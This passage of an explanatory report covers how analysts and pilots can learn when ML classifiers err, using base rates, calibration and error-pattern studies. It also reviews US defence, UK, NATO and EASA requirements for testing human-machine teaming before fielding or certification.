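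A threshold on the score gives limited protection against unfamiliar input. A threshold of 70% would still have let through the earlier crane truck, which scored 92%. Some systems separately check whether an image resembles the training data, and the analyst should know how many unfamiliar vehicles this check caught in tests. Without such a check, the analyst has to notice unfamiliar vehicles, and the function allocation should include that task. The analyst then has to know which vehicle types the training set covered and be able to recognise a vehicle of any other type without help from the label.

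### What a positive label is worth

How often a label is right depends on both the classifier and the mix of vehicles on the road. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90% of armoured vehicles as armoured (its detection rate) and wrongly labels 5% of other vehicles as armoured (its false-alarm rate).

Near the front, half of the vehicles are armoured. Out of 1,000 vehicles, the system labels 450 of the 500 armoured ones as armoured, along with 25 of the 500 others. Of these 475 labels, 450, or 95%, are correct.

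On a road far behind the front, 2% of vehicles are armoured. Of 1,000 vehicles there, the software correctly labels 18 of the 20 armoured ones, but it also labels 49 of the 980 others as armoured. Only 18 of the 67 positive labels, or 27%, are now right, even though the software and the display have not changed.

In general, with detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and a share π of armoured vehicles,

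share of positive labels that are right = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

The calculation is easier to remember in odds. A positive label multiplies the odds that a vehicle is armoured by d/f, here 90/5 = 18. Near the front the odds go from 1:1 to 18:1, and on the rear road from 1:49 to 18:49. If fewer than one vehicle in 19 is armoured, a positive label is more likely to be wrong than right. The Patriot crews in 2003 faced a far more lopsided mix.

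Vehicles not flagged as armoured, by contrast, are more likely to be misclassified near the front. There, 50 of the 525 unflagged vehicles are armoured, almost one in ten, compared with 2 of 933 on the rear road. An analyst with limited time should therefore spend more of it on unflagged vehicles near the front and on flagged vehicles in the rear.

Developers cannot put π in a manual because it varies by place and day. The unit has to estimate it from intelligence reports or recently checked labels. The detection and false-alarm rates can also change with conditions, so figures measured on clear ground could mislead an operator in snow, even with a perfect estimate of π.

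### What a confidence score means

Confidence scores, which give a probability for each vehicle, solve this problem only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match observed accuracy. For example, labels scored 80% should be right about 80% of the time. To check this, testers group labels by score and count how many in each group are right. The invented figures below are for the label "armoured vehicle".

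| Score shown | Calibrated classifier, half of vehicles armoured | Overconfident classifier, half of vehicles armoured | The calibrated classifier, unchanged, where 2% are armoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 right | 50 of 100 right | 3 of 100 right |
| 80% | 80 of 100 right | 62 of 100 right | 8 of 100 right |
| 95% | 95 of 100 right | 75 of 100 right | 28 of 100 right |
| 99% | 99 of 100 right | 85 of 100 right | 67 of 100 right |

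The last column is calculated from the odds. Moving from a road where half the vehicles are armoured to one where 2% are divides the odds that a vehicle is armoured by 49, if each type of vehicle looks the same in both places. A score of 95% means odds of 19:1, which become 19:49, or 28%. Developers can correct the scores if they know the new mix, so an analyst needs to know whether anyone has corrected them for the current area.

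Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A classifier that is right 94% of the time and attaches "94%" to every label is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the analyst decide which labels to check. Bansal and colleagues also point to research showing that people have trouble interpreting probabilities, and even a system's stated accuracy. A requirement phrased in counts avoids some of that trouble: "of ten vehicles with this score on this road, about how many are armoured?"

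### Version, controls and time

The operator must also know which version is running, because a retrained model may make errors that the previous version did not. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) recommends that developers keep updates compatible with what users expect. When an update is not compatible, the operator needs a short statement of the conditions in which the model now performs better or worse. Two ground stations may run different versions in the same week, so the screen should show the version number.

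To intervene effectively, an operator must know what each control does in the current mode and whether its effect lasts. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready did not intend to fire, and the 737 MAX software acted again after pilots had countered it. In a milder case, the analyst's corrected label might revert when the vehicle passes under a bridge and the software treats it as a new object. An analyst who doesn't expect this may think the error is fixed when it has reappeared on the commander's screen.

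An operator can use only those options for which there is enough time. A truck moving at 60 km/h towards a wood 600 metres away will be out of sight in 36 seconds. If a second sensor needs 45 seconds to get into position, asking for it won't help, and any function allocation that depends on it has to change. On an approach at 140 knots and a normal three-degree slope, the pilot with the runway detector descends about 12 feet per second. If the software marks a taxiway as the runway at 300 feet and the pilot must decide at 200 feet whether to land, the pilot has about eight seconds to notice the error, check and choose.

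The finished list for the vehicle classifier might look like this, again with invented standards:

| Item | What the analyst must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Features | Name the dirt track as a possible cause when a bus gets a military label |
| Operating envelope | Sort 20 clips into tested and untested conditions with at most two mistakes |
| Errors by condition | Say which vehicles the software tends to miss or mislabel in snow |
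| "Don't know" | Say what an "unknown" label and a missing box can each mean |
| Confidence and base rate | Estimate, for a given road and score, how many of ten labels are right, to within two |
| Unfamiliar input | Pick out from 15 photographs the vehicle types missing from the training set |
| Version | Find the version number and name the conditions that changed since the last one |
| Intervention and time | Correct a label within five seconds, and say when it is too late for a second sensor |

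### Whether people can learn when a system errs

A list like this is useful only if the errors follow a pattern people can learn. Bansal and colleagues tested what makes a pattern learnable, using a game set on an assembly line. Participants saw objects that differed in features such as colour, shape and size, and an AI called Marvin advised whether each was defective. They could accept the advice or press a button that gave them the right answer. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and using the button earned nothing. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so participants could not learn to do the job themselves and had to learn when Marvin was wrong to score well. The researchers hired 25 online workers for each condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying.

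In the simplest conditions, Marvin erred on one combination of two features, for example on every object that was both red and square. Participants scored higher in these conditions than when Marvin erred on two such combinations. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose, because there were more possible patterns. In one worker's task, Marvin was wrong about all small circles, and the worker learned this gradually. The worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, learned those separately, made another mistake on a red one, and only then saw that colour was irrelevant. Most of this worker's mistakes came before round 45.

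The researchers then made the pattern less consistent. When Marvin erred on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern, and never on others, participants still improved over time, but more slowly. When it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, the share of correct decisions stayed close to 50% and hardly improved. Real classifiers resemble this last case, since the classifier in the snow example also makes errors on clear ground.

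The payoffs may account for some of that failure. Accepting the advice pays only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. In the last condition, the advice was right 85% of the time outside the pattern, so accepting it there earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when all errors lay inside the pattern. Participants therefore had less to gain from learning the pattern, and a worker who kept pressing the button lost little. The experiment shows that these people did not learn the inconsistent pattern in the rounds they had, but it does not show whether a trained analyst would learn it over several months with feedback.

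Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider giving up a little accuracy to make a model's errors predictable. Under their payoffs, a model that is 90% accurate and errs only in a pattern the user has learned earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 cents per object, while a model that is 93% accurate with unpredictable errors earns 0.93 × 4 − 0.07 × 16 = 2.6 cents. If the user never learns the pattern, the first model earns only 2 cents, less than the second.

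Few later experiments have tested this directly. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, still describes comparisons of error patterns as scarce. The closest support comes from *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), which reports a war-game study using AIs with planted failures. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood such a condition chose better when to use the AI, and in this case could also draw the enemy out of the quadrant. Similarly, an analyst might ask the drone crew for a different angle on a vehicle instead of accepting or rejecting a doubtful label. The paper suggests that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one, though the study did not compare the two.

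In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, so people did not seem to mind that the tool failed where a person would succeed. However, both patterns were about equally easy to spot, and Anthis and colleagues leave varying how easily people can learn a pattern to future work.

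Stringham and colleagues gave 20 people descriptions of a language model's strengths and weaknesses. Afterwards, 18 of them were better at predicting which questions it would get wrong, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). The study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions before and after, so some of the gain may come from repetition. Participants got worse on four topics, apparently because they applied a description to questions it did not fit. Their accuracy on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%. An analyst who has learned "be careful in snow" could similarly distrust correct labels on pale sand.

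### Rare failures and the limits of a short list

One objection is that the list will omit the failures that matter most. A person can remember perhaps a dozen conditions, while a model with millions of parameters can fail on combinations of conditions that nobody has tested. Stringham and colleagues found some support for this when they sorted several language models' errors on school mathematics problems by type of problem. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, only one type passed their threshold, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors. For the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, five types passed and accounted for 37.6%, so most of both models' errors fell outside these types. The stronger model's errors were also harder to summarise, so better models may leave operators with less to learn and more that they cannot foresee. A short list might also do harm if analysts assume that everything not on it is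 safe.

The reply is that an operator doesn't have to predict every failure, only to predict well enough to choose between the available actions. If acting on a right label brings a gain G and acting on a wrong one brings a loss L, both compared with not acting, then acting is worthwhile when the chance that the label is right exceeds

L / (L + G)

In Marvin's game this threshold is 16/20, or 80%. For the analyst it varies with each recommendation. Keeping the drone on a vehicle for another minute does little harm if the label is wrong, so a label that is right 27% of the time may be enough. Reporting the vehicle as a possible target requires a much more reliable label, and on the rear road almost no label is reliable enough on its own. The analyst can guard against both known and unknown failures by never reporting a target in this area on the label alone.

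A second source can provide evidence that a mental model cannot. If another sensor has the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and errs independently of the first, its agreement multiplies the odds by 18 again, from 18:49 to 324:49. The chance that the vehicle is armoured rises from 27% to 87%. If the second sensor's software learned from the same images, its errors may coincide with the first one's, and its agreement may add very little. The operator therefore also needs to know whether the two sensors err together.

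A warning that the Patriot system could mistake a descending aircraft for a missile would have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, and they did not need to know how the software worked. Even with the warning, waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

The reply is convincing where the operator has time and either an independent check or an easy alternative. It fails where a rare error leads directly to an irreversible act and nothing the operator can see would reveal the error. Adding facts to the list will not help in that case, so the team has to change the function allocation, restrict the conditions of use, or choose a model whose errors people can anticipate.

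## What military rules require before fielding

The evidence a development team must present before a system enters service depends on a handful of documents, some binding and some advisory. In the US Department of Defense, directives set policy, instructions cover how to carry it out, and manuals give the procedures. All three are binding on the department's organisations. Guidebooks and frameworks are advisory, although test teams often get more practical help from them.

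The central binding text for ML systems is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how well a weapon destroys its target. Each service's operational test agency must follow the manual. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed no change to it in entries up to 10 July 2026.

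The manual builds on the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs all operational tests. It requires trained operators to use a system that represents what units will receive, in realistic conditions that include extremes of weather and terrain. A demonstration in which the developer's engineers run the vehicle classifier would not qualify. Testers may reuse data from earlier events only after checking whether later hardware or software changes, such as retraining the model, have undermined those data.

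The new instruction replaced the operational-test rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020). The 2020 instruction called for actual operators to work through complete scenarios during developmental testing, but only in a passage on business systems, the department's own administrative software.

### The human-machine items in Manual 5000.101

The manual tells test agencies to evaluate "human-machine integration" and lists eight things this includes. Each is paraphrased below with a question it raises about the vehicle classifier.

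| What testers must evaluate | A question for the vehicle classifier |
|---|---|
| Tasks: what the system, including the human, should do, how, and what might prevent it | Who searches the road for vehicles that have no box? |
| Usability | Can the analyst change a label without losing sight of the vehicle? |
| Accuracy, unintended tasks, response time and workload | How often is the label wrong, and how soon does it appear? |
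| Whether the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, inside the operating envelope and on leaving it | Can the analyst tell in advance which clips will produce bad labels? |
| Confidence between user and system | Does the analyst act on labels, and on which ones? |
| Whether the user recognises unexpected behaviour and reacts to it | If a label flips between two frames, does the analyst hold back the recommendation? |
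| Instructions and resources for users | Do the handbook and the practice clips cover snow? |
| Effectiveness and suitability of the human-machine team | Does the commander get better recommendations, in time to use them? |

The fourth item comes closest to testing a mental model. It requires prediction as well as interpretation, so an analyst who can explain a wrong label only afterwards does not satisfy it. It also applies outside the operating envelope, so testing it requires clips from conditions the classifier was not built for. The manual requires test agencies to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see and that includes examples unlike those used in training. This set can supply the clips. Its stated purpose is to test the model, but a test team could also show the clips to analysts and record who notices that something has changed.

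The wording implies that a system visibly "exits" its envelope, as an aircraft does when it climbs too high. This is true of a drone that flies from clear ground into snow, but an analyst using a brittle classifier has no such boundary to watch for.

The third item is hard to apply because it can be read in two ways. Human-factors specialists normally use "workload" for the demands a job places on a person. The manual defines it as how much work the system can handle, and defines response time as how quickly the system responds to the user. A narrow reading would let testers report how many video feeds the software processes without checking whether an analyst can keep up with them. A wider reading would require that check, because the first item counts the human as part of the system. A careful assessor would measure both the software's capacity and the analyst's ability to keep up.

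The fifth item refers to "the existence of confidence" between user and system, and adds that the user should be able to interpret the system's decisions. Read literally, it favours confidence even when the system doesn't deserve it, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had plenty of confidence in theirs. The manual does not mention over-reliance or automation bias, so a team that wants to test for them has to do so under the sixth item, on recognising unexpected behaviour. A questionnaire about trust would be a weak way to satisfy the fifth item, as the comparison of West Point cadets with the public suggests.

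Under the seventh item, testers evaluate the training material itself. If analysts accept wrong labels on snowy footage and no practice clip showed snow, the course is at fault. Testers who record only that the analysts completed their training would miss this fault.

### A teaming strategy with no prescribed content

Every programme needs a test strategy before testing starts, and the Department of Defense's manual requires it to include a "human-machine teaming evaluation strategy". The manual does not describe this further or specify what testers should compare the human-machine team with. Its glossary defines accuracy, precision (the share of positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of real positives that the model finds), but has no entry for teaming.

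Whether a test shows a gain or a loss can depend on the comparison chosen. In the earlier example, an analyst alone labelled 800 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, the classifier alone 900, and the two together 885. The combined result is a clear gain over the unaided analyst but a loss against the software, and a strategy using either comparison would comply with the manual. Programmes therefore need to specify the comparison in the strategy before anyone has seen results.

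The manual also requires a strategy to contain model cards, short documents that state what a model can do, its limits and how it performed in tests. Program managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organisations help to write that access into contracts. These rules are mainly meant to help testers evaluate the model, but the people who write the operator's list can also use this material to find the conditions in which the classifier performs poorly. Without a right to it, a team would have to rely on the contractor's description of those conditions.

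### Reinforcement learning and generative AI

The manual focuses on supervised learning, which it calls the most mature area for its procedures. It excludes reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards), generative AI (which includes language models) and "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to extend the manual when test procedures for these types have matured.

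The authors thus had in mind systems like the vehicle classifier, not a language model that writes the commander's summary of the same video. Instruction 5000.98 applies to the department's systems whatever technique they use, so trained operators still have to test the summary tool under realistic conditions. But no binding list requires testers to check whether the commander can predict when a summary will be wrong.

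The manual's scope is unclear for a product that contains both the classifier and the summary tool. It covers one component, but says that tests should focus on models as integrated with one another. The scope is also not fully consistent, because test plans must account for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content. An assessor could reasonably apply all eight items to the whole product, since none of them depends on how the model learned.

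The exclusion matters more now than it did in 2024. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) set out seven priority projects to speed up military use of AI. One concerns AI agents for battle management, and developers commonly build such agents on language models.

### Directive 3000.09 and weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), on autonomy in weapon systems, adds requirements for weapons. States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for their international talks (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate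 levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

Its requirements for the interface are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and it must show them the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must also establish training, and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how the system works and what it can and cannot do under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

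A display could meet the interface requirements and still mislead the operator. It might label a crane truck "Armoured vehicle, 92%" in easily read text, with a green status light and a working off switch. The training requirement does more to prevent this error because it covers the system's limitations, and an assessor can link it directly to the manual's item on prediction. The manual also requires test plans to satisfy the directive where it applies.

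The directive covers functions in weapon systems, including armed aircraft that people fly remotely, so whether it applies to the classifier depends on which system the software is part of. On an armed drone, software that points out possible targets to an operator can count as a semi-autonomous function. The same software could fall outside the directive if it runs at a ground station that receives video from an unarmed drone, even when another aircraft later strikes on the analyst's recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating such a chain of software as a weapon system in its own right. That would cover the ground-station case, but it could also bring much ordinary intelligence software under rules written for weapons.

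On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, also ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, so that it keeps pace with AI. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which recommended tighter definitions. Assessors who rely on the 2023 wording should first confirm that it is still in force.

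A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the department would protect service members, allies and partners if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. He was warning about possible effects, so his letter is not evidence of what a revision did. A yearly review could equally help, since the operator provisions were written when few weapons contained learned components.

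Congress may set its own rules. *S. 4697*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced on 8 June 2026, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's draft legislation is more detailed than the House's defence bill, which mostly requires the Pentagon to update the directive and leaves it more discretion. The article describes final passage as uncertain.

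### The HSI instruction and the CDAO framework

DoD Instruction 5000.95, dated 1 April 2022, governs human systems integration (HSI) in acquisition. It requires program managers to plan for HSI across all its domains but has no special procedure for machine-learning systems. It is useful to an assessor earlier in the program, when managers decide who will operate the system and how many operators there will be. Without those decisions, nobody can say who the "trained operators" in an operational test should be. Manual 5000.101 cites the instruction only for planning simulations used in tests.

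The CDAO published a framework for testing HSI in AI-enabled systems in April 2024. It gives test teams 13 concepts to consider, grouped by stage of the operator's work: observe and orient, decide, and act. The stages come from the OODA loop, a model of combat decisions taught to US officers. For the classifier, the first group would cover whether the analyst notices the box and understands how reliable the label is in this light and on this road. The second would cover how the analyst chooses between accepting the label and asking for another sensor, and the third whether the analyst can carry out that choice before the truck reaches the wood.

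This arrangement helps a team find the stage at which a failure occurred. The crew that shot down the Tornado misunderstood what they saw, which is a first-stage failure. The director in the second Patriot shootdown went wrong at the third stage, and better symbols would not have prevented it. The manual's eight items do not separate these stages, so the framework can give a teaming strategy some structure that the manual does not.

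Use of the HSI framework is voluntary, however. CDAO (2024) announced it with three others, on testing models, integrated systems and operations, and described them as groundwork for more detailed guidance. Manual 5000.101, issued about seven months later, makes the CDAO responsible for issuing guidance and best practices but does not list the framework among its references. In January 2026 the department's AI strategy refocused the office on "foundational enablers" for accelerating priority projects. The strategy did not withdraw the framework, but it suggests that further advice on testing operators may have to compete for the office's attention.

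### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) normally has a mandatory first part and a second part that offers guidance. JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and requires designers to build in the means for them to do so. The ministry also makes named senior officers responsible for applying the policy in their parts of defence.

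The British approach starts from who is responsible for a system and how its design supports understanding, whereas Manual 5000.101 starts from what testers must evaluate. A British assessor would have a firmer basis for objecting to a design that gives the analyst no way to learn the classifier's limits, while an American assessor has a more specific list to test against. Neither the British "appropriately" nor the American "appropriate" provides a numerical standard.

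NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, is more general and commits allies to six principles of responsible use. The explainability principle requires applications to be appropriately understandable. The governability principle calls for suitable interaction between people and machines and for the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not include a test procedure, so allies who share a classifier could accept all six and still disagree about whether their analysts understand it well enough.

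### Qualities without pass marks

Manual 5000.101 sets no numerical pass mark for any of its eight items. It requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions, but a sound evaluation showing that users mostly cannot would still satisfy the manual's wording. The results then "inform" a judgement about whether the system is effective and suitable, and someone else decides whether to field it.

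The department has good reason not to set a single pass mark, because the same tolerance for error can require different marks for the same software. Suppose a commander will tolerate at most five harmless vehicles reported as possible targets for every 1,000 vehicles that pass. On the rear road in the earlier example, the classifier wrongly labels 49 vehicles as armoured, so analysts must reject at least 44 of those labels, or 90%. Near the front it makes 25 such errors, so they must reject at least 20, or 80%. Each pass mark also needs a minimum rate for accepting correct labels, because an analyst who rejected every label would meet both marks while missing every armoured vehicle.

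This argument does not explain why the manual doesn't require each programme to set its own pass marks. The manual comes close to requiring them for the model, when it refers to repeating training until the model reaches performance figures defined in the programme's requirements, but it has no similar sentence for the operator. Test agencies must also define what makes a test adequate, but the manual's examples concern data, such as how far the test images differ from the training images, and not how many operators should take part or how many system errors each should face. A test in which five analysts each see two wrong labels might count as an evaluation of the sixth item, but the result would be nearly worthless.

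Programmes can fill the gap through their requirements. Instruction 5000.98 calls for test planning to begin alongside the acquisition strategy, partly so that testers can help make requirements measurable. A requirement might state that analysts must reject 90% of false "armoured vehicle" labels on a road like the rear one, and accept a stated share of the true ones, within the time the job allows. If the requirement covers only the classifier's accuracy, testers can still report that analysts accept its errors, but the contractor has met its obligation and the program manager has no agreed threshold for calling the result a failure.

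In January 2026 a new joint process replaced JCIDS, through which the Pentagon had long reviewed what the services asked industry to build, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's acquisition university. Measures of operator understanding will have to be included early in the new process, because once a test has produced a figure such as 70%, people who want to field the system can easily persuade themselves that 70% was what they needed.

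## What civil aviation authorities require before approval

Civil aviation rules already require cockpit equipment to behave in ways pilots can predict. The EU rule is CS 25.1302, in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certification specifications (CS) for large aeroplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a closely matching US rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, in 2013. Neither rule mentions machine learning. EASA has since published guidance on machine learning and drafted rules based on it, but the rules were still proposals in September 2026, so applicants depend heavily on the older cockpit rule.

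### The existing cockpit rule

A manufacturer must show that qualified pilots, once trained on the equipment, can safely carry out every task that its intended function involves. The rule has four paragraphs:

- (a) The cockpit must have the controls and information that the tasks require.
- (b) Controls and information must be clear and usable in the time available, and must make pilots aware of the effects of their actions where safety depends on it.
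- (c) "Operationally relevant" behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task.
- (d) As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service.

EASA's main text on ML is its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, March 2024). It explains that paragraphs (a) to (c) are meant to reduce the errors that design contributes to, and (d) to keep the remaining errors from affecting safety.

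Under the authorities' guidance on the rule, the word "operationally" covers what the crew must understand about a system to plan and act, but not its internal logic. For example, a pilot has to know that the autopilot will level the aircraft off at the selected altitude, but not how it filters its altitude readings. Pilots therefore don't need an explanation of a learned model's parameters. But they are still expected to know what the system will do in foreseeable circumstances, which is hard to achieve with a runway detector that loses the runway in low sun on one approach and finds it on the next.

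To show compliance, the applicant lists the pilot's tasks and judges how new, complex and interconnected the equipment is. The more the equipment departs from approved designs, the more closely the authority examines it. The evidence can include comparisons with approved equipment, design descriptions, analysis, and trials with pilots in mock-ups, simulators and aircraft. Comparison is weak evidence for a learned system, because a runway outline it produces may look like an approved symbol but go wrong for different reasons. The rule sets no maximum error rate for crews, and according to EASA's summary of the guidance, the probabilities of crew error are impossible to predict. Approval therefore depends on judgement, as it does under the US military's manual.

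EU law gives air traffic controllers no equivalent protection. EASA notes that Regulation 2017/373, the common rules for air traffic services, does not require anyone to consider human factors when designing equipment. A provider that changes its system must assess the safety of the equipment, procedures and people involved, but does not have to check whether a controller can predict a tool's advice.

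### Levels of AI by the human's role

EASA sorts applications by how much they leave to the end user, its term for the person using them. The examples below come from its concept paper.

| Level | Role left to the human | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Decides as before, with better information | Display that detects and marks other aircraft |
| 1B | Decides with the help of suggestions | Assistant that proposes a diversion |
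| 2A | Oversees automatic decisions or actions under a fixed division of tasks | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for an approach |
| 2B | Works out strategy jointly with the system and can reassign tasks | Virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with one pilot |
| 3A | Overrides the system when needed, without watching it constantly | One person managing several drones |
| 3B | None | Fully autonomous flight |

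EASA's (2026) paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities also lists a Level 0, which covers automated information processing with no direct user and no link to a decision.

The level determines how much human-factors guidance applies. At Level 1A, EASA expects no change in how people interact with the equipment and considers the existing interface rules sufficient. Specific guidance on explanations begins at Level 1B. Relying on the existing rules is reasonable if pilots read the new display as they read the old one, but a display that leaves the decision to people can still mislead them, as the missile symbol misled the Patriot crew. A runway detector that only draws an outline closely resembles EASA's traffic display, so its maker could argue for Level 1A and rely on CS 25.1302 alone.

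The gap affects the products closest to service. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035.

### What the end user learns, and when

The concept paper lists its expectations as numbered objectives, most of which begin "the applicant should". Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover operational explainability, which means giving end users understandable information on how the system reached its results. They do not cover engineers' need to understand the model.

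Under EXP-10, the applicant decides for each output whether the user needs an explanation. EXP-11 requires explanations to have "a clear and unambiguous form", and EXP-17 requires them to be valid. Under EXP-12, the user must be able to use the explanation "to assess the appropriateness of the decision / action", so one that merely reassures the pilot would not meet this objective. EASA suggests that explanations might include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, the weight it gave to each factor, or the source of its data.

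EXP-15 makes the applicant define when the explanation will be available, considering the urgency of the situation, the user's needs and the operational effect. EXP-16 lets the user ask for more detail. EASA distinguishes several moments:

- Before the flight, pilots learn in training how the system works, so that they can later interpret its actions for themselves. EASA calls this latent explainability.
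- Before an action that affects the conduct of the flight, the crew receives information in time to prepare. If a system could lower the undercarriage, for example, the crew would need to know beforehand because this changes the aircraft's performance.
- During an action, the crew learns about decisions with long-term effects.
- After an action, the crew can get an explanation that would have been useless or distracting in an emergency.

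Under EXP-13, the amount of detail depends on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and "the general trust given to the system". EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those with little trust may ask for more. Applied mechanically, this would give the least information to pilots who trust the system too much, even though they most need a reason to check it.

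Other objectives concern warnings that the system may be unreliable. EASA calls the conditions that the designer specifies for the system its operational design domain (ODD), as distinct from the operating envelope, which is established by testing. EXP-04 calls for an indication of confidence in the output, and EXP-05 for monitoring whether the inputs stay inside the ODD, in both range and distribution. Distribution matters because brightness and camera angle can each be within limits but occur in a combination that the training images hardly covered. Under EXP-18, users' training must include procedures for handling the results of this monitoring. EXP-19 requires information about unsafe conditions to reach users in time for them to act.

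These may be the most useful objectives in the paper for a pilot, since a warning that the camera image is outside the ODD calls for a definite response. They protect less against brittleness, because a model can fail on an image that passes every check.

### Teaming, speech and error

Objectives HF-01 to HF-09 cover human-AI teaming. EASA distinguishes cooperation (Level 2A) from collaboration (Level 2B). In cooperation, the system helps users reach their own goal under a fixed division of tasks. In collaboration, both work towards a shared goal and can change the plan. EASA wrote most of the HF objectives for collaboration. HF-03 calls for shared awareness of the situation. Under HF-04, the system must request a cross-check from the user when procedures require one, and leave time for a veto. Under HF-06, it must share its diagnosis of an abnormal situation, including the root cause and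 likely consequences.

Under HF-05 and HF-07, the system should propose a better solution when the crew's strategy is poor, and should detect "poor decision-making by the end user in a time-critical situation". People under stress do fixate on one plan, so timely advice from the system could prevent an accident. But wrong advice could cause one, because people often give way to a machine's contrary advice, as they did in the simulated decisions to kill. HF-05 gives the crew a way to reject a proposal, but showing that this function works does not show that pilots will reject the bad proposals and keep the good ones.

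Objectives HF-10 to HF-25 deal with speech, gesture and other ways of interacting. If a system uses natural speech, it should tell users when they may have misunderstood (HF-11), avoid interrupting other communication (HF-14) and provide information on its "capabilities and limitations" (HF-15). EASA's reason for HF-15 is that human-like conversation can make users too optimistic about what the system can do. Under HF-21, users can switch speech off, but the system must then give them the same information in another way.

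EASA lists over-reliance among the new problems that AI may cause. It expects errors of commission to become more likely from Level 1B to 2A and again to 2B. In HF-26, EASA asks designers to minimise design-induced errors and suggests means that include rigorous testing with a broad range of users. HF-27 covers breakdowns in the division of work, such as when a pilot thinks the system is handling a task that is actually the pilot's.

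Under HF-28 to HF-30, systems should tolerate users' errors, make them detectable and inform the user. The suggested methods mostly concern faulty input: the system reads back a value, checks its format or asks for it again. These methods would catch a wrong radio frequency, but they do little to stop a pilot from accepting an outline that the system has mistakenly drawn around a taxiway. Under HF-31, the system should "diagnose the failure and present the pertinent information". Software can diagnose a disconnected camera, but a confident misidentification may trigger no diagnosis. An applicant could therefore satisfy the objectives on error and failure management without reducing over-reliance.

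### Proposals and rules in force

| Text | Date | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1302 and 14 CFR 25.1302 | 2007 and 2013 | In force |
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Published guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal, not yet final |
| Second proposal, for individual aviation sectors | Planned for 2026 | In preparation |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August |

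The concept paper can still influence an approval. Until binding rules exist, EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which records how a project will deal with an issue the general rules leave open. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, has mentioned several AI certification projects and said a traffic detection system might be approved in early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. This was a forecast and does not show that EASA approved the system.

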